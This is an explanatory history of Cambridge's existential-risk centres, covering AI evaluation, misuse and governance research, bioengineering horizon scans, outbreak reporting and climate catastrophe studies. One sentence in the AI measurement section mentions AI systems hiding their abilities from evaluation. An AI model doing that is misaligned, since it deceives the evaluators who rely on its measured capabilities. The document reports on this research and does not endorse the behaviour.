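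In the other paper, Burden and Hernández-Orallo objected to the habit of dividing AI into "narrow" and "general" systems, with nothing in between. They proposed treating generality, capability and the degree of control over a system as quantities. A system could then be very capable but narrow, or general but weak, and the risks would differ accordingly. To show that such measurements were possible, they demonstrated how to calculate these quantities for simple agents in a toy environment, far simpler than a commercial AI system.

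In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone proposed identifying warning signs of a breakthrough by asking experts which milestones in AI research depend on which others, and mapping the answers. A milestone that many later advances depend on is a "canary", and reaching it would be a reason to expect rapid progress and prepare for it. The method relies on experts knowing which abilities lead to which, and AI researchers have often been wrong about that.

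Researchers at CFI continued the work on measurement into 2025. A typical benchmark gives an AI system a percentage score, which is little help in predicting how it will do on a different test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo, instead rated individual questions on 18 scales for the amount and kind of knowledge or reasoning they require. They tested 15 language models and drew up an ability profile for each. By comparing a model's profile with the demands of a new question, they could predict fairly well whether the model would answer it correctly. This is more useful for safety than ranking models by score, since a hospital or a ministry wants to know whether a system will fail at the task it is given there. The method is less informative about systems that hide their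 abilities.

### Malicious use

CSER's best-known AI publication is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. It began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, companies and campaign groups. The paper covers what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or would probably exist within about five years. It leaves out accidents and superintelligence.

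They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and therefore more common, to make new kinds of attack possible, and to make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, is an example. A criminal who researches a victim and writes a personal message is more likely to succeed than one who sends the same message to a million people, but the research takes time. AI could do the research and the writing, so the criminal could send personal messages to many people. They applied similar reasoning to physical attacks, for example with drones, and to politics, where they worried about fake videos and mass surveillance.

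They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that AI researchers think about misuse before they publish. They took computer security as their model, because people in that field have long had to decide when and how to reveal weaknesses that others could exploit.

The forecasts have held up well: machine-written phishing and convincing fake videos are now common. The report's influence is harder to establish. The University of Cambridge credits CSER with changing international norms on the publication of AI research, in an account written to show the benefits of the university's work. A year after the report, the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. But OpenAI staff had helped write the report, and the company may well have been planning to restrict publication already, so at least some of the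 influence may have run from OpenAI to the report.

In 2019, Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya considered how openly researchers should publish their results, using research on fake images, audio and video as their main case. They set out the options between full release and secrecy, such as releasing a system in stages or only to certain people, and tried to explain why reasonable researchers disagreed. They did not say which results researchers should withhold, but their approach was probably more useful to a company deciding what to release than a recommendation would have been.

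### The idea of an AI race

Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, and CSER's Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Politicians and company leaders had begun to speak of a race for AI, and the paper distinguished the dangers of such talk from those of an actual race.

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It makes other countries look like enemies, discourages careful discussion of what AI is for, and may start a real race. Developers in a real race have a reason to cut corners on safety, because the careful ones fall behind. The winner might also hold a great deal of power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers avoid the language of racing and present AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

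One objection is that companies and governments compete because they have something to gain, and a change of vocabulary won't alter that. A 2020 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues partly answers this. They argued that mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other owes more to misunderstanding, and less to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. They added that countries can agree on practical matters without sharing the same principles, and recommended translating key documents and exchanging researchers. Their account of the mistrust seems right about AI ethics, where much of the Chinese debate was unavailable in English. It is less convincing about military power or advanced computer chips, where each government may understand the other's aims well.

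CSER also lists a 2022 article by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl on claims of new arms races. They pointed out that American leaders had been wrong about such races before, for example when they believed in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that Americans had described a race with China to build superintelligence with little evidence that China was taking part. Belief in a race can start one if both sides act on it, so an argument that was sound about the past may not stay sound for long. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also tried to put the case for cooperation into practice and, according to CSaP, has co-chaired the AI governance programme of the World AI Conference, a large annual event in China.

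Avin has also studied the same problem through a game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as governments and AI companies, making decisions as the technology advances. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) collected the organisers' observations from 43 games. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and international agreements often appeared but did not always hold. Cybersecurity was also critical, because one side's lead is of little use if another can steal its work. The people who reported these patterns had also designed or run the game, and its rules may have produced some of the results.

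### Checking what developers do

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies were following them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), on which Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with a large international group, examined ten mechanisms for making such promises checkable. Four involved institutions: audits by outsiders, teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for people who report bias or safety problems, and a shared record of incidents. Three involved software, such as logs that show how developers built a system. Three involved hardware, including measuring a project's use of computing power more precisely and giving academics more computing power so that they could test companies' claims.

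The group acknowledged that these mechanisms would not guarantee good behaviour. An auditor has nothing to check if a company makes no clear promises, and most of the mechanisms depended on the companies' cooperation.

In 2020, CSER researchers commented on the European Commission's plan to require checks on high-risk AI systems before companies could sell them. They wanted independent testing centres to carry out the checks, and urged the Commission not to weaken the proposal. The resulting law, passed in 2024, lets the makers of most high-risk systems do the checks themselves. In a separate submission to the British Parliament, CSER researchers warned against buying military AI before it was safe and secure, and asked for clear rules about which senior officials would be accountable for mistakes.

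Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for something governments could control without a company's goodwill. Developers mainly need data, algorithms and computing power to train an advanced AI system. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Computing power comes from physical chips, and the paper lists four features that make it easier to govern: large data centres are hard to conceal, governments can deny someone chips, they can count chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

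Governments could use this control to keep a register of advanced chips and learn who could train the most powerful systems. They could direct computing power towards useful research, for instance by giving it to universities. They could also enforce rules, perhaps with chips that would run a very large training project only after several parties had agreed to it, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person's consent.

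The paper also describes the risks of its own proposal. A government that can see and ration computing power could spy on companies or favour its friends, so the paper recommends applying controls only to very large projects. As algorithms improve, developers can also reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, so a limit that catches dangerous systems today will miss equally capable ones later. Controls on computing power may therefore delay the spread of an ability, mostly at the frontier, without preventing it. OpenAI employees helped to write this paper too. They brought knowledge that academics lacked, but their company had an interest in how such rules turned out.

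### Whose research was it?

Few of these results belong to CSER alone. CSER and CFI both present AI:FAR's output as their own research. Of nine peer-reviewed papers that CSER reported in the summer of 2020, four concerned AI, and AI:FAR also claimed at least two of them. CFI lists the article about CSER's bibliography of catastrophe research among its recent papers on AI safety, though AI is only one of the bibliography's many subjects. Adding the two centres' publication lists together would count a good deal of work twice.

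A stricter separation would have made the accounts clearer but might have made the research worse. CSER's rationale was that people who study different dangers learn from one another, which is harder if everyone who understands AI works elsewhere. In 2020 Asaf Tzachor, who studied food systems, and Lalitha Sundaram, a biologist, joined Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh in a paper on using AI against Covid-19. They argued that ethical checks had to be made faster in an emergency rather than dropped. In a study of AI in farming that year, 72 specialists answered questions that a pure AI centre might not have asked, about where food supply chains were vulnerable and where AI could help. The need was greatest in developing countries, which were also least able to use the technology.

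CFI's existence also made it easier for CSER to spend its own limited money on other risks. CSER's recruits that same summer included researchers working on unnoticed epidemics and on global justice. Without CFI, CSER might have felt obliged to put most of its new posts into AI, or another university might have won the Leverhulme money. CSER gave up the chance of ten years' secure funding for itself, although the trust may never have offered that.

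The original division of subjects is now hard to recognise. In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *New faculty at ITH* introduced Alexandru Marcoci as an assistant professor at CSER with a focus on AI. He studies its effects on social and democratic institutions, a subject that in 2015 would have seemed closer to CFI's work. Risks from the most advanced AI, once CSER's speciality, are now studied largely at AI:FAR, whose director belongs to CFI. CSER still works in that field too. Avin remains at the centre, which in 2025 advertised a one-year post on how AI affects biological risk.

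### After the Leverhulme grant

CFI's ten-year grant was due to run out in 2026, and the centre's recent posts suggest that several smaller sources of funding have taken its place. The most secure is teaching. In early 2025 CFI advertised a permanent post, *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*, citing student demand and a plan to expand its courses. Few earlier posts at CSER or CFI had been permanent. CFI was also recruiting an assistant professor in the social science of AI, and had filled both posts by October 2025. It teaches two master's degrees on the ethics of AI, one of them part-time for people with careers, and was considering a doctoral programme.

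Other funding is tied to specific projects. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, pays for a programme with the University of Bonn on fair and sustainable digital technology, for which CFI was hiring in July 2025. A donor connected with Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college, funded an eighteen-month fellowship on the economic, social and climate effects of AI data centres, to begin in spring 2026. The partnerships have also changed. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024, and CFI named only Imperial and Berkeley as partners in the assistant professor's advertisement, though another of its 2025 advertisements still included Oxford.

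In 2026 CFI also had a new executive director, Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, that organisation is concerned with the inclusive and fair use of AI. Adams said on her appointment that she wanted AI to develop in the public interest.

Permanent teaching posts offer CFI more security than fixed-term grants, and they provide much of the lasting employment that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for in 2015. But students on an ethics degree want to learn about many subjects besides catastrophe, so CFI has to appoint people who can teach those subjects. Research on the most extreme risks from AI still depends heavily on donors who care specifically about those risks. Tallinn's $280,000 for AI:FAR would pay a few researchers for perhaps a year.

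## Biological risk research, and the case for hiring specialists

CSER's first grants leaned towards philosophy and social science, but in 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that it would later win more grants for hiring scientists. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* lists biological risk among the fields in which he wanted deeper expertise, and CSER was about to interview candidates for a postdoctoral position in it.

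The case for hiring specialists is that an outsider to biology often can't tell a serious danger from a minor one. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Governments control dangerous microbes largely through lists of names. Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but some produce toxins, and American officials had to rewrite their rules to cover one of the toxic strains. A lawyer might find such a list clear, but a microbiologist would notice that the danger depends on what an organism does, which its name doesn't reliably indicate. Specialists can also talk to laboratory scientists as colleagues, which helps when trying to change how laboratories work.

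However, a centre of eight or ten people can afford only one or two biologists, and an expert on viruses may know little about crops. Inviting other specialists to a workshop is much cheaper than hiring them. People who work in a field also have an interest in its growth. Wintle and colleagues, many of whom worked in bioengineering, warned that well-meaning security measures might do the industry more damage than the threats themselves. They may be right, but people with that interest would be likely to think so.

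### Rules for biotechnology

CSER's biological research began with the governance of biotechnology. Catherine Rhodes specialised in this and also worked on biosecurity. CSER also collaborated with Cambridge's synthetic biology network, which gave it access to biologists it did not employ.

Gene drives were an early topic at CSER, which planned a workshop on them for 18 October 2016 with Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Luke Alphey, a specialist in genetically modified insects. A parent normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so an introduced trait can spread through a wild population and possibly a whole species. It might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, or clear an island of predators that people brought there. It might also disrupt food webs, or leave a gap that another disease-carrying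 insect fills.

Researchers have tried to limit this danger by splitting a drive into several unlinked parts, which separate over the generations until the drive stops working. Public consent is a separate problem. When a Florida county voted on releasing genetically engineered mosquitoes (which did not carry a gene drive), 57% of voters were in favour, but 65% of voters in the area chosen for the trial were against.

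### The scan of 2017

CSER's largest early project on biology was a horizon scan of bioengineering, for which it consulted outside specialists instead of hiring them. The 27 participants, all based in Britain or the United States, came from universities, companies and the security field. The organisers left out policymakers because they wanted people close to new research.

Each participant proposed two to five issues that might have a large effect on society. To keep the proposals comparable, the organisers sent them one topic written at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the middle level. "Regulation of bioengineering" would have been too broad, and a single conference too narrow. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues.

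The participants then scored every issue anonymously from 1 to 1,000 for its plausibility, novelty and likely impact over roughly the next 20 years. Some people give high marks to almost everything, so the organisers converted the marks to z-scores by subtracting each person's average mark and dividing by their standard deviation. For someone whose marks averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 200, a mark of 800 became 1.5. The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and let participants rescue any that were about to drop out, which left 34 issues.

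Two or three people looked into each remaining issue before a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016. They generally had not proposed the issue and were not experts on it, so every issue had some critics who were new to it. After discussing all 34 issues, the participants scored them again in private. They made two changes to the top 20, merging one issue into another and replacing brain–machine interfaces, which they judged outside the subject.

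| Issue in the 2017 list | When most relevant |
|---|---|
| Biofuels from artificial photosynthesis and captured carbon | Under 5 years |
| Crops with more efficient photosynthesis | Under 5 years |
| New kinds of gene drive | Under 5 years |
| Human genome editing | Under 5 years |
| Growth of military research in bioengineering | Under 5 years |
| 3D printing of body parts and tissue engineering | 5–10 years |
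| Treatments that alter the body's microbes | 5–10 years |
| Vaccines and medicines from plants | 5–10 years |
| Illegal drugs from engineered organisms | 5–10 years |
| Microbes with an altered genetic code | 5–10 years |
| Automated design and testing of organisms | 5–10 years |
| Genetic data in place of physical samples | 5–10 years |
| Computer security in automated laboratories | 5–10 years |
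| Effects of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources | 5–10 years |
| Corporate espionage and biological crime | 5–10 years |
| New makers of medicines | Over 10 years |
| Adaptable technologies against new pandemics | Over 10 years |
| Weaknesses in lists of dangerous organisms | Over 10 years |
| Open alternatives to patents | Over 10 years |
| Protection of the industry's infrastructure | Over 10 years |

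The final scores were so close that Wintle and colleagues did not rank the 20.

The entry on military research is among the closest to CSER's purpose. In 2014 DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided almost 60% of US funding for synthetic biology. One of its programmes aimed to protect crops by using insects to carry engineered viruses to them. The panel feared that others could use such technology to do harm. They also described how defensive research can feed an arms race, because preparing for an enemy's weapons may mean developing the same capabilities, which then alarms the enemy.

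Many of the other issues have little to do with the end of civilisation. 3D-printed organs may strain health budgets, and espionage may hurt seed companies, but neither is likely to kill millions. This is partly because the panel wanted novel issues. It dropped the extreme risk from small malicious groups because people in the field already knew about it, although a similar fear had led Rees to help found CSER. Wintle and colleagues acknowledged that the 20 issues were not necessarily the most important.

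The participants also agreed less than a joint list suggests. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.15 in the first round. Wintle and colleagues called this substantial, and it was more than chance would produce, but two typical participants would have ranked the issues very differently. The final list also leaned towards medicine, even though more participants worked on food, farming and the environment.

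### Briefing the treaty bodies

In December 2017 Lalitha Sundaram presented the scan to a meeting of countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. CSER reported that Wintle and Christian Boehm then presented it in The Hague to the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. CSER also wrote a policy brief for governments and other organisations whose decisions depend on developments in biotechnology.

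The scan suited these audiences because both treaties ban purposes rather than particular technologies. A weapon is illegal however it is made, so new science does not make the bans outdated, but to enforce them governments still have to know what has become possible. The chemical weapons body has permanent staff and advisers to keep it informed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no equivalent, and its members were still considering a formal way to review new science when Sundaram wrote about the two treaties several years later.

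### A second scan, with different people

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new. They started with 83 issues, reduced these to 41 and again finished with 20. Only 25 people could attend the workshop in October 2019, and the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among those absent.

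The organisers changed the procedure by secretly asking two participants to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop, because groups tend to overlook unlikely events with large effects. Six of the nine issues from the first pair reached the shortlist. Discussion also had a large effect, as 11 of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that deliberation worked, but it could equally mean that the result depended on who took part.

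The new list gave more attention to climate change, with entries on hardier crops and carbon capture. It also covered the influence of wealthy donors on research, police use of DNA databases, and the misuse of drugs that act on the brain. Gene drives stayed on the list, but the focus moved from malaria to farm pests. Kemp and colleagues attributed the differences to a wider definition of bioengineering, a more varied panel, and real changes in the world. Because all three applied at once, comparing the lists can't show how much the field itself had changed.

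The outcomes of the 2017 issues are easier to check. By the second scan, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited, and plants with improved photosynthesis had grown about 20% more in a field trial. The panel had expected both subjects to matter within five years. It had put adaptable vaccine technologies more than ten years away, but by May 2020 developers were already testing COVID-19 vaccines built on work against other diseases. The second scan's prediction that machine learning would transform protein design within five years has held up very well. Three scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on protein design and structure prediction.

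### COVID-19 and the turn to outbreaks

CSER drafted its report on the winter's work in February 2020 and later added a note that the pandemic had postponed some events and recruitment (CSER 2020). By then "Global Catastrophic Biological Risks" was one of its four research areas. Clarissa Rios Rojas, who had contributed to the second scan, joined in March. She had a doctorate in molecular biology, but her job was to study how to make public policy for global risks.

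The pandemic exposed a gap in CSER's research. Its two scans looked for new developments in bioengineering, but whatever the origin of COVID-19, governments struggled mainly with old tasks such as detecting cases and protecting hospitals. In 2021 Luke Kemp, who had led the second scan, published another foresight exercise, on the most critical questions for Britain's biosecurity. He noted that an international index had ranked the country second in the world for health security the year before the pandemic. Such a ranking is evidently a poor guide to how a government will cope.

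CSER also began to employ people who study outbreaks. Freya Jephcott works on epidemics that go unnoticed. Charlotte Hammer, whom the centre hired for its master's degree, is an assistant professor specialising in health security.

Hammer's study shows how different this work is from the scans. In *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) analysed 3,077 notices that the World Health Organization (WHO) published between 1996 and 2023. Researchers often use these notices as data on outbreaks, but the WHO does not issue one for every outbreak. It considers whether a country needs help, whether the public is likely to be interested, and whether news of the outbreak is already out.

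They sorted 78 diseases by how they spread and modelled the number of notices per month, allowing for regular cycles. Influenza A had the most notices, at 798, followed by Ebola with 349. Among countries, China had the most, at 269. Notices overall followed a yearly cycle, as did those on airborne diseases and on diseases carried by insects and ticks. Notices on diseases spread through food, water or faeces followed a nine-month cycle, which matches no season and is hard to explain biologically.

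They also compared reporting before and after two major events. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO published about 3.8 more notices a month on airborne diseases. During COVID-19 it published about 3.7 fewer a month across all diseases, compared with an average of 9.2. The fall could reflect overworked officials, less travel or fewer outbreaks of other diseases, and the counts alone don't show how much each contributed. Trends in the notices therefore partly reflect the WHO's publishing habits, not just how common outbreaks are.

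The comparison between hemispheres is less reliable, because Quah and colleagues put the "African Meningitis Belt" in the southern hemisphere, although it lies north of the equator. The error probably affects few notices, because most name a country.

### AI and biology

CSER has returned to the subject of biological weapons in its recent work on AI. In an article for Cambridge's engineering biology network, Sundaram argues that whether AI would make such weapons easier to acquire depends on the type of AI, who is using it and the stage of the work. Written instructions are unlikely to be enough, because biology relies on practical skills learned in a laboratory, and anyone making a weapon would also have to test it physically.

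Sundaram draws on a March 2025 report by the American National Academies, which found that AI was most useful for design and did not necessarily make the move from computer to laboratory easier. AI has improved quickly since then, so the report's findings on particular tools may already be out of date. She does not regard the need for practical skill as a permanent protection, because AI-assisted training and automated laboratories could reduce it, and biologists have good reasons to want both. She also asks who would want to cause such harm, and worries that AI could spread stories that make biological weapons seem useful or necessary.

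Her caution is a good argument for employing specialists. A biologist knows how often experiments fail, while someone who knows only the software could easily assume that a good answer from a chatbot leads straight to a working weapon. CSER has also run seminars on the technical questions, how different countries assess the risk, and international rules.

In January 2026 Anthony Torres-Ruesta joined the centre to study AI's role in preparing for epidemics and pandemics. Wolfson College's *Dr Anthony Torres-Ruesta* describes his doctorate in Singapore on how the immune system contributes to disease when malaria parasites and certain viruses infect the same host, and his later work on Singapore's response to COVID-19. At CSER he studies whether AI will widen the gap between well-prepared and badly prepared countries, and how people might misuse it. He also plans to design tools and policies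 for governing AI.

Like Sundaram and Rios Rojas, he trained as a biologist and then worked on policy at CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast was therefore more accurate about the staff's training than about their daily work. This is reasonable for a small centre without laboratories, since biologists who want to do experiments have better places to work.

The centre's biological risk research has moved partly towards public health. An undated staff list, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, lists Rhodes only as an affiliate, while Hammer and Jephcott hold research or teaching posts. "Emerging health-security risks" were a main topic of CSER's 2026 conference, according to C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026). But Sundaram still works on biotechnology and the weapons treaties, and concern about AI has given that older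 subject new importance.

### Did the advice change policy?

CSER has had plenty of access to policymakers. It reported "extensive policy-maker interest" in the first scan (CSER, 2018), and later wrote that academics and governance specialists had praised the scan's findings and method. Both accounts are the centre's own, and neither identifies a decision that the scan changed.

The centre has also advised the British government directly. With BioRISC, a biosecurity group at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, it submitted evidence to the Cabinet Office on the country's Biological Security Strategy. CSER and BioRISC recommended:

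- working more closely with academics and civil society;
- monitoring new science, and its governance abroad, continuously;
- promoting more practical and forward-looking education in biological security;
- using a wider range of horizon-scanning methods;
- treating biological security as connected with other risks, such as climate change.

The government published a new strategy in 2023. It probably received advice this general from several sources, so even a close match between the two documents would be weak evidence that CSER influenced the strategy.

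Other scans have had clearer effects. Antarctic researchers followed theirs with a plan for the technology, transport and cooperation they would need, and national programmes used it to guide their spending. Wintle and colleagues cited this example in 2017 and suggested a similar follow-up with government officials on bioengineering. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues still listed a policy-focused scan, with more involvement from regulators, among the next steps.

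## Environmental risk research: biodiversity, climate catastrophe and volcanoes

CSER's founders wanted to study threats that people create. Environmental damage is one of these, but it was an awkward subject for a small centre. In 2012 thousands of researchers already worked on climate change, which had its own treaty, while hardly anyone worked on superintelligence. Environmental damage also builds up over decades, so it looks less like a catastrophe than a pathogen escaping from a laboratory does.

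In *Extreme Risks and the Global Environment*, which describes its research stream of that name, CSER notes that people depend on ecosystems for food, water and energy. Ecosystems can absorb a good deal of gradual damage, but beyond a tipping point they may change abruptly. In some regions, an ecosystem collapse could threaten hundreds of millions of lives. Climate change could also make countries less secure and so raise the chance of other catastrophes. CSER acknowledges that nobody knows how likely such events are.

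It also aimed to examine "tail risk", the small chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. It cites the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who estimated that a medium-high emissions path carried about a 10% chance of eventual warming of 6°C and about a 3% chance of 10°C. These estimates are very uncertain, but a 10% chance of 6°C would justify study by a centre on extreme risk.

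The researchers available at Cambridge also shaped this work. Dasgupta had spent much of his career on the economics of nature, and Cambridge had one of the world's strongest groups of conservation scientists, including Sutherland.

### The Vatican workshops

In May 2014 Dasgupta co-organised a workshop on sustainability with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Rees is often credited as an organiser too, though the University of Cambridge names only Dasgupta. Afterwards Dasgupta spoke to the Pope and encouraged him to talk about climate change in his speeches. The Vatican published a report from the workshop in April 2015, with Dasgupta as one of four corresponding authors. According to the university, the report "partly informed" *Laudato si'*, the papal letter on the environment that followed in May.

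That claim is modest and believable, but it is less clear that CSER deserves credit for the achievement. CSER had no researchers in May 2014, and the Vatican had good reason to listen to Dasgupta whether or not he advised the centre.

He helped organise another Vatican workshop in 2017, on species extinction, which led to the book *Biological Extinction*. In spring 2019 the British government chose him to lead a review of the economics of biodiversity. CSER, whose management board he then chaired, listed the appointment among its highlights.

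### Who paid for the stream

By spring 2019, Extreme Risks and the Global Environment was one of CSER's four research areas. In January 2025 CSER's website still listed it, as one of seven headings. CSER gives no starting date for it and names no funder.

The most easily traced funding was tied to individual researchers. CSER and the Centre for Endowment Asset Management at Cambridge's business school jointly funded the post of Ellen Quigley, who worked on climate change and investment. Lara Mani, a volcano specialist, came to CSER on the second grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. There is no sign that environmental research ever had a large grant of its own, as AI research did at CFI. Its subjects therefore depended a good deal on who happened to be in Cambridge and what they already knew.

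### Counting waterbirds

Tatsuya Amano, an ecologist who had worked in Cambridge since 2011, held posts at both CSER and the zoology department. According to CRASSH's *Tatsuya Amano*, his project at CSER was to use data and expert judgement to estimate how likely catastrophic changes in ecosystems were to cause existential risks. His best-known paper from this period, published in *Nature* in December 2017, was on a different question.

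In *Successful conservation of global waterbird populations depends on effective governance*, Amano, Székely and colleagues investigated where waterbirds were declining and why. Birds are a useful guide to the state of wetlands because volunteers have counted them for decades. The team used 2.46 million counts of 461 species at 25,769 sites, nearly all from two long-running surveys. They used only January and February counts to keep the figures comparable. They then estimated how each species' numbers had changed between 1990 and 2013 in each square of a global grid.

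They then tested eight possible explanations, including climate change, population growth, the spread of farming and the loss of surface water. The strongest predictor was how effectively a country's authorities make and enforce rules. Numbers fell most where governance was weak, as in western and central Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and South America. In South America they fell by an average of 0.95% a year, or 21% over 25 years. Protected areas helped, but only in countries with more effective governance. In Iran, for example, dams and poor water management have dried out some protected wetlands.

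The headline of the university's press release, *Political instability and weak governance lead to loss of species, study finds* (2017), is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The study found a correlation, and well-governed countries differ from badly governed ones in many other ways. Amano and colleagues checked that the result held after allowing for national wealth, but they had to assume that a general measure of governance reflects how well a country looks after its environment.

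This result is important for conservation because governments often measure their progress by the area they protect. It is less closely connected to existential risk. CSER had argued that damage to nature could cause societies to collapse, whereas Amano showed that weak states are bad for nature. If both are true, each kind of decline could speed up the other, but the waterbird data cover only the effect of weak states on nature.

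### Farming, investment and cooling the planet

Amano also worked on a 2018 study of high-yield farming led by Andrew Balmford, a Cambridge conservation scientist. The team measured environmental damage per tonne of food, because intensive farms often look worse when it is measured per hectare. For example, a farm that grows ten tonnes per hectare may cause 50% more pollution per hectare than one that grows five, but the second farm needs twice as much land to grow the same food, so it pollutes more in total. Across four kinds of farming, systems that used less land per tonne often did less harm per tonne in other ways too. The benefit to wildlife depends on protecting the land that farmers no longer need.

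The argument continued in 2025, when *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* restated the case while conceding that high yields can have drawbacks such as poorer animal welfare. Damien Beillouin and colleagues replied in *Beyond yields* that the proposed methods resembled those of the Green Revolution, the twentieth-century spread of new crop varieties and fertiliser, and could prolong the damage from agricultural chemicals. In *Why a nuanced, pragmatic focus on yields is essential*, Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025) answered that they did not want intensive farming to continue unchanged. A world that can't feed itself without clearing its forests has fewer options in a crisis, though this debate is not about the end of civilisation.

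Quigley studied how large investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, could reduce climate and biodiversity risks. She also wrote a report on how newspapers rank business schools and presented it in Davos and Shanghai. According to CSER, the *Financial Times* promised a full review of its ranking system four days later. The report may have helped, but the newspaper was probably already considering a review, since such decisions seldom take only four days.

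Geoengineering fitted CSER's original purpose better, because it is a powerful technology with a catastrophic risk of its own. In 2014 the centre failed to get funding for a post on cooling the planet with sulphate particles. Currie wrote in 2018 about the difficulty of regulating geoengineering research without stifling it, and the political scientist Olaf Corry visited in 2019 to study its international politics. In 2021 Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp examined the worst outcomes of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. They concluded that the largest danger was probably "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if something interrupted the spraying. A world with such a system might be better off than a hot one in the typical case but worse off in the extreme case, which a government that looked only at the average would miss.

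### Climate Endgame

The stream's most prominent publication is *Climate Endgame*, an article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had neglected the worst possible effects of climate change, including worldwide collapse and human extinction. Kemp was the only one of the eleven authors at CSER. The others included some of the best-known scientists in the field, such as Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton, and gave the article an authority on climate that CSER alone could not have provided.

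"Climate Endgame" defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Its evidence that such warming was under-studied came mainly from earlier reviews. Two of these used software to search the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for mentions of different temperatures. Warming of 3°C or more was mentioned less often than its likelihood would justify, and over time the reports had shifted towards 2°C and below. Another review covered 2,143 papers on climate and health and found that only 189 (9%) discussed more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had been on catastrophic climate change. Kemp was also an author of the first text search, so the evidence was less independent than it may seem.

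Kemp and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C, so governments want to know about warming in that range. Climate scientists dislike sounding alarmist, and the IPCC works by consensus. How one disaster leads to another is also harder to study.

They thought high temperatures were likely enough to deserve attention. The policies of the time put the world on course for 2.1°C to 3.9°C of warming by 2100. The climate might also respond more strongly than expected. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, but it gives an 18% chance that the warming would exceed 4.5°C.

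Their research agenda had four parts:

- how extreme climate change would alter the Earth over the long term, including whether it could cause mass extinctions;
- how it could lead to death and illness on a huge scale, through famine, extreme weather, war and disease;
- how fragile societies are, and how a shock in one place could spread through politics, trade or finance;
- how to combine this evidence, together with other global dangers, in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

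"Climate Endgame" (2022) called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which could encourage research as the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C had done.

The article also estimates how many people would live in extreme heat by about 2070. The team compared temperatures from nine climate models with a projection of where people would live, looking for places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Such places now cover 0.8% of the Earth's land, mostly in the Sahara and around the Gulf, and about 30 million people live there. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in places that hot by 2070. Many of these places are in countries that are already politically unstable, and a few of the affected countries have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

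The estimate counts people exposed to heat and does not directly measure how many would die or move. For food, the article cites a study of the four largest maize-producing regions. The yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rose from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

### The dispute over Climate Endgame

Several researchers wrote to the journal in reply. All agreed that catastrophic outcomes deserve study, but Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, denied that such outcomes were neglected. They found that about half the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on the effects of climate change were of the most extreme emissions scenarios, which many experts now think implausible. The scenario behind the figure of 2 billion assumes that the world still burns a great deal of coal in 2100 and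 has no climate policy.

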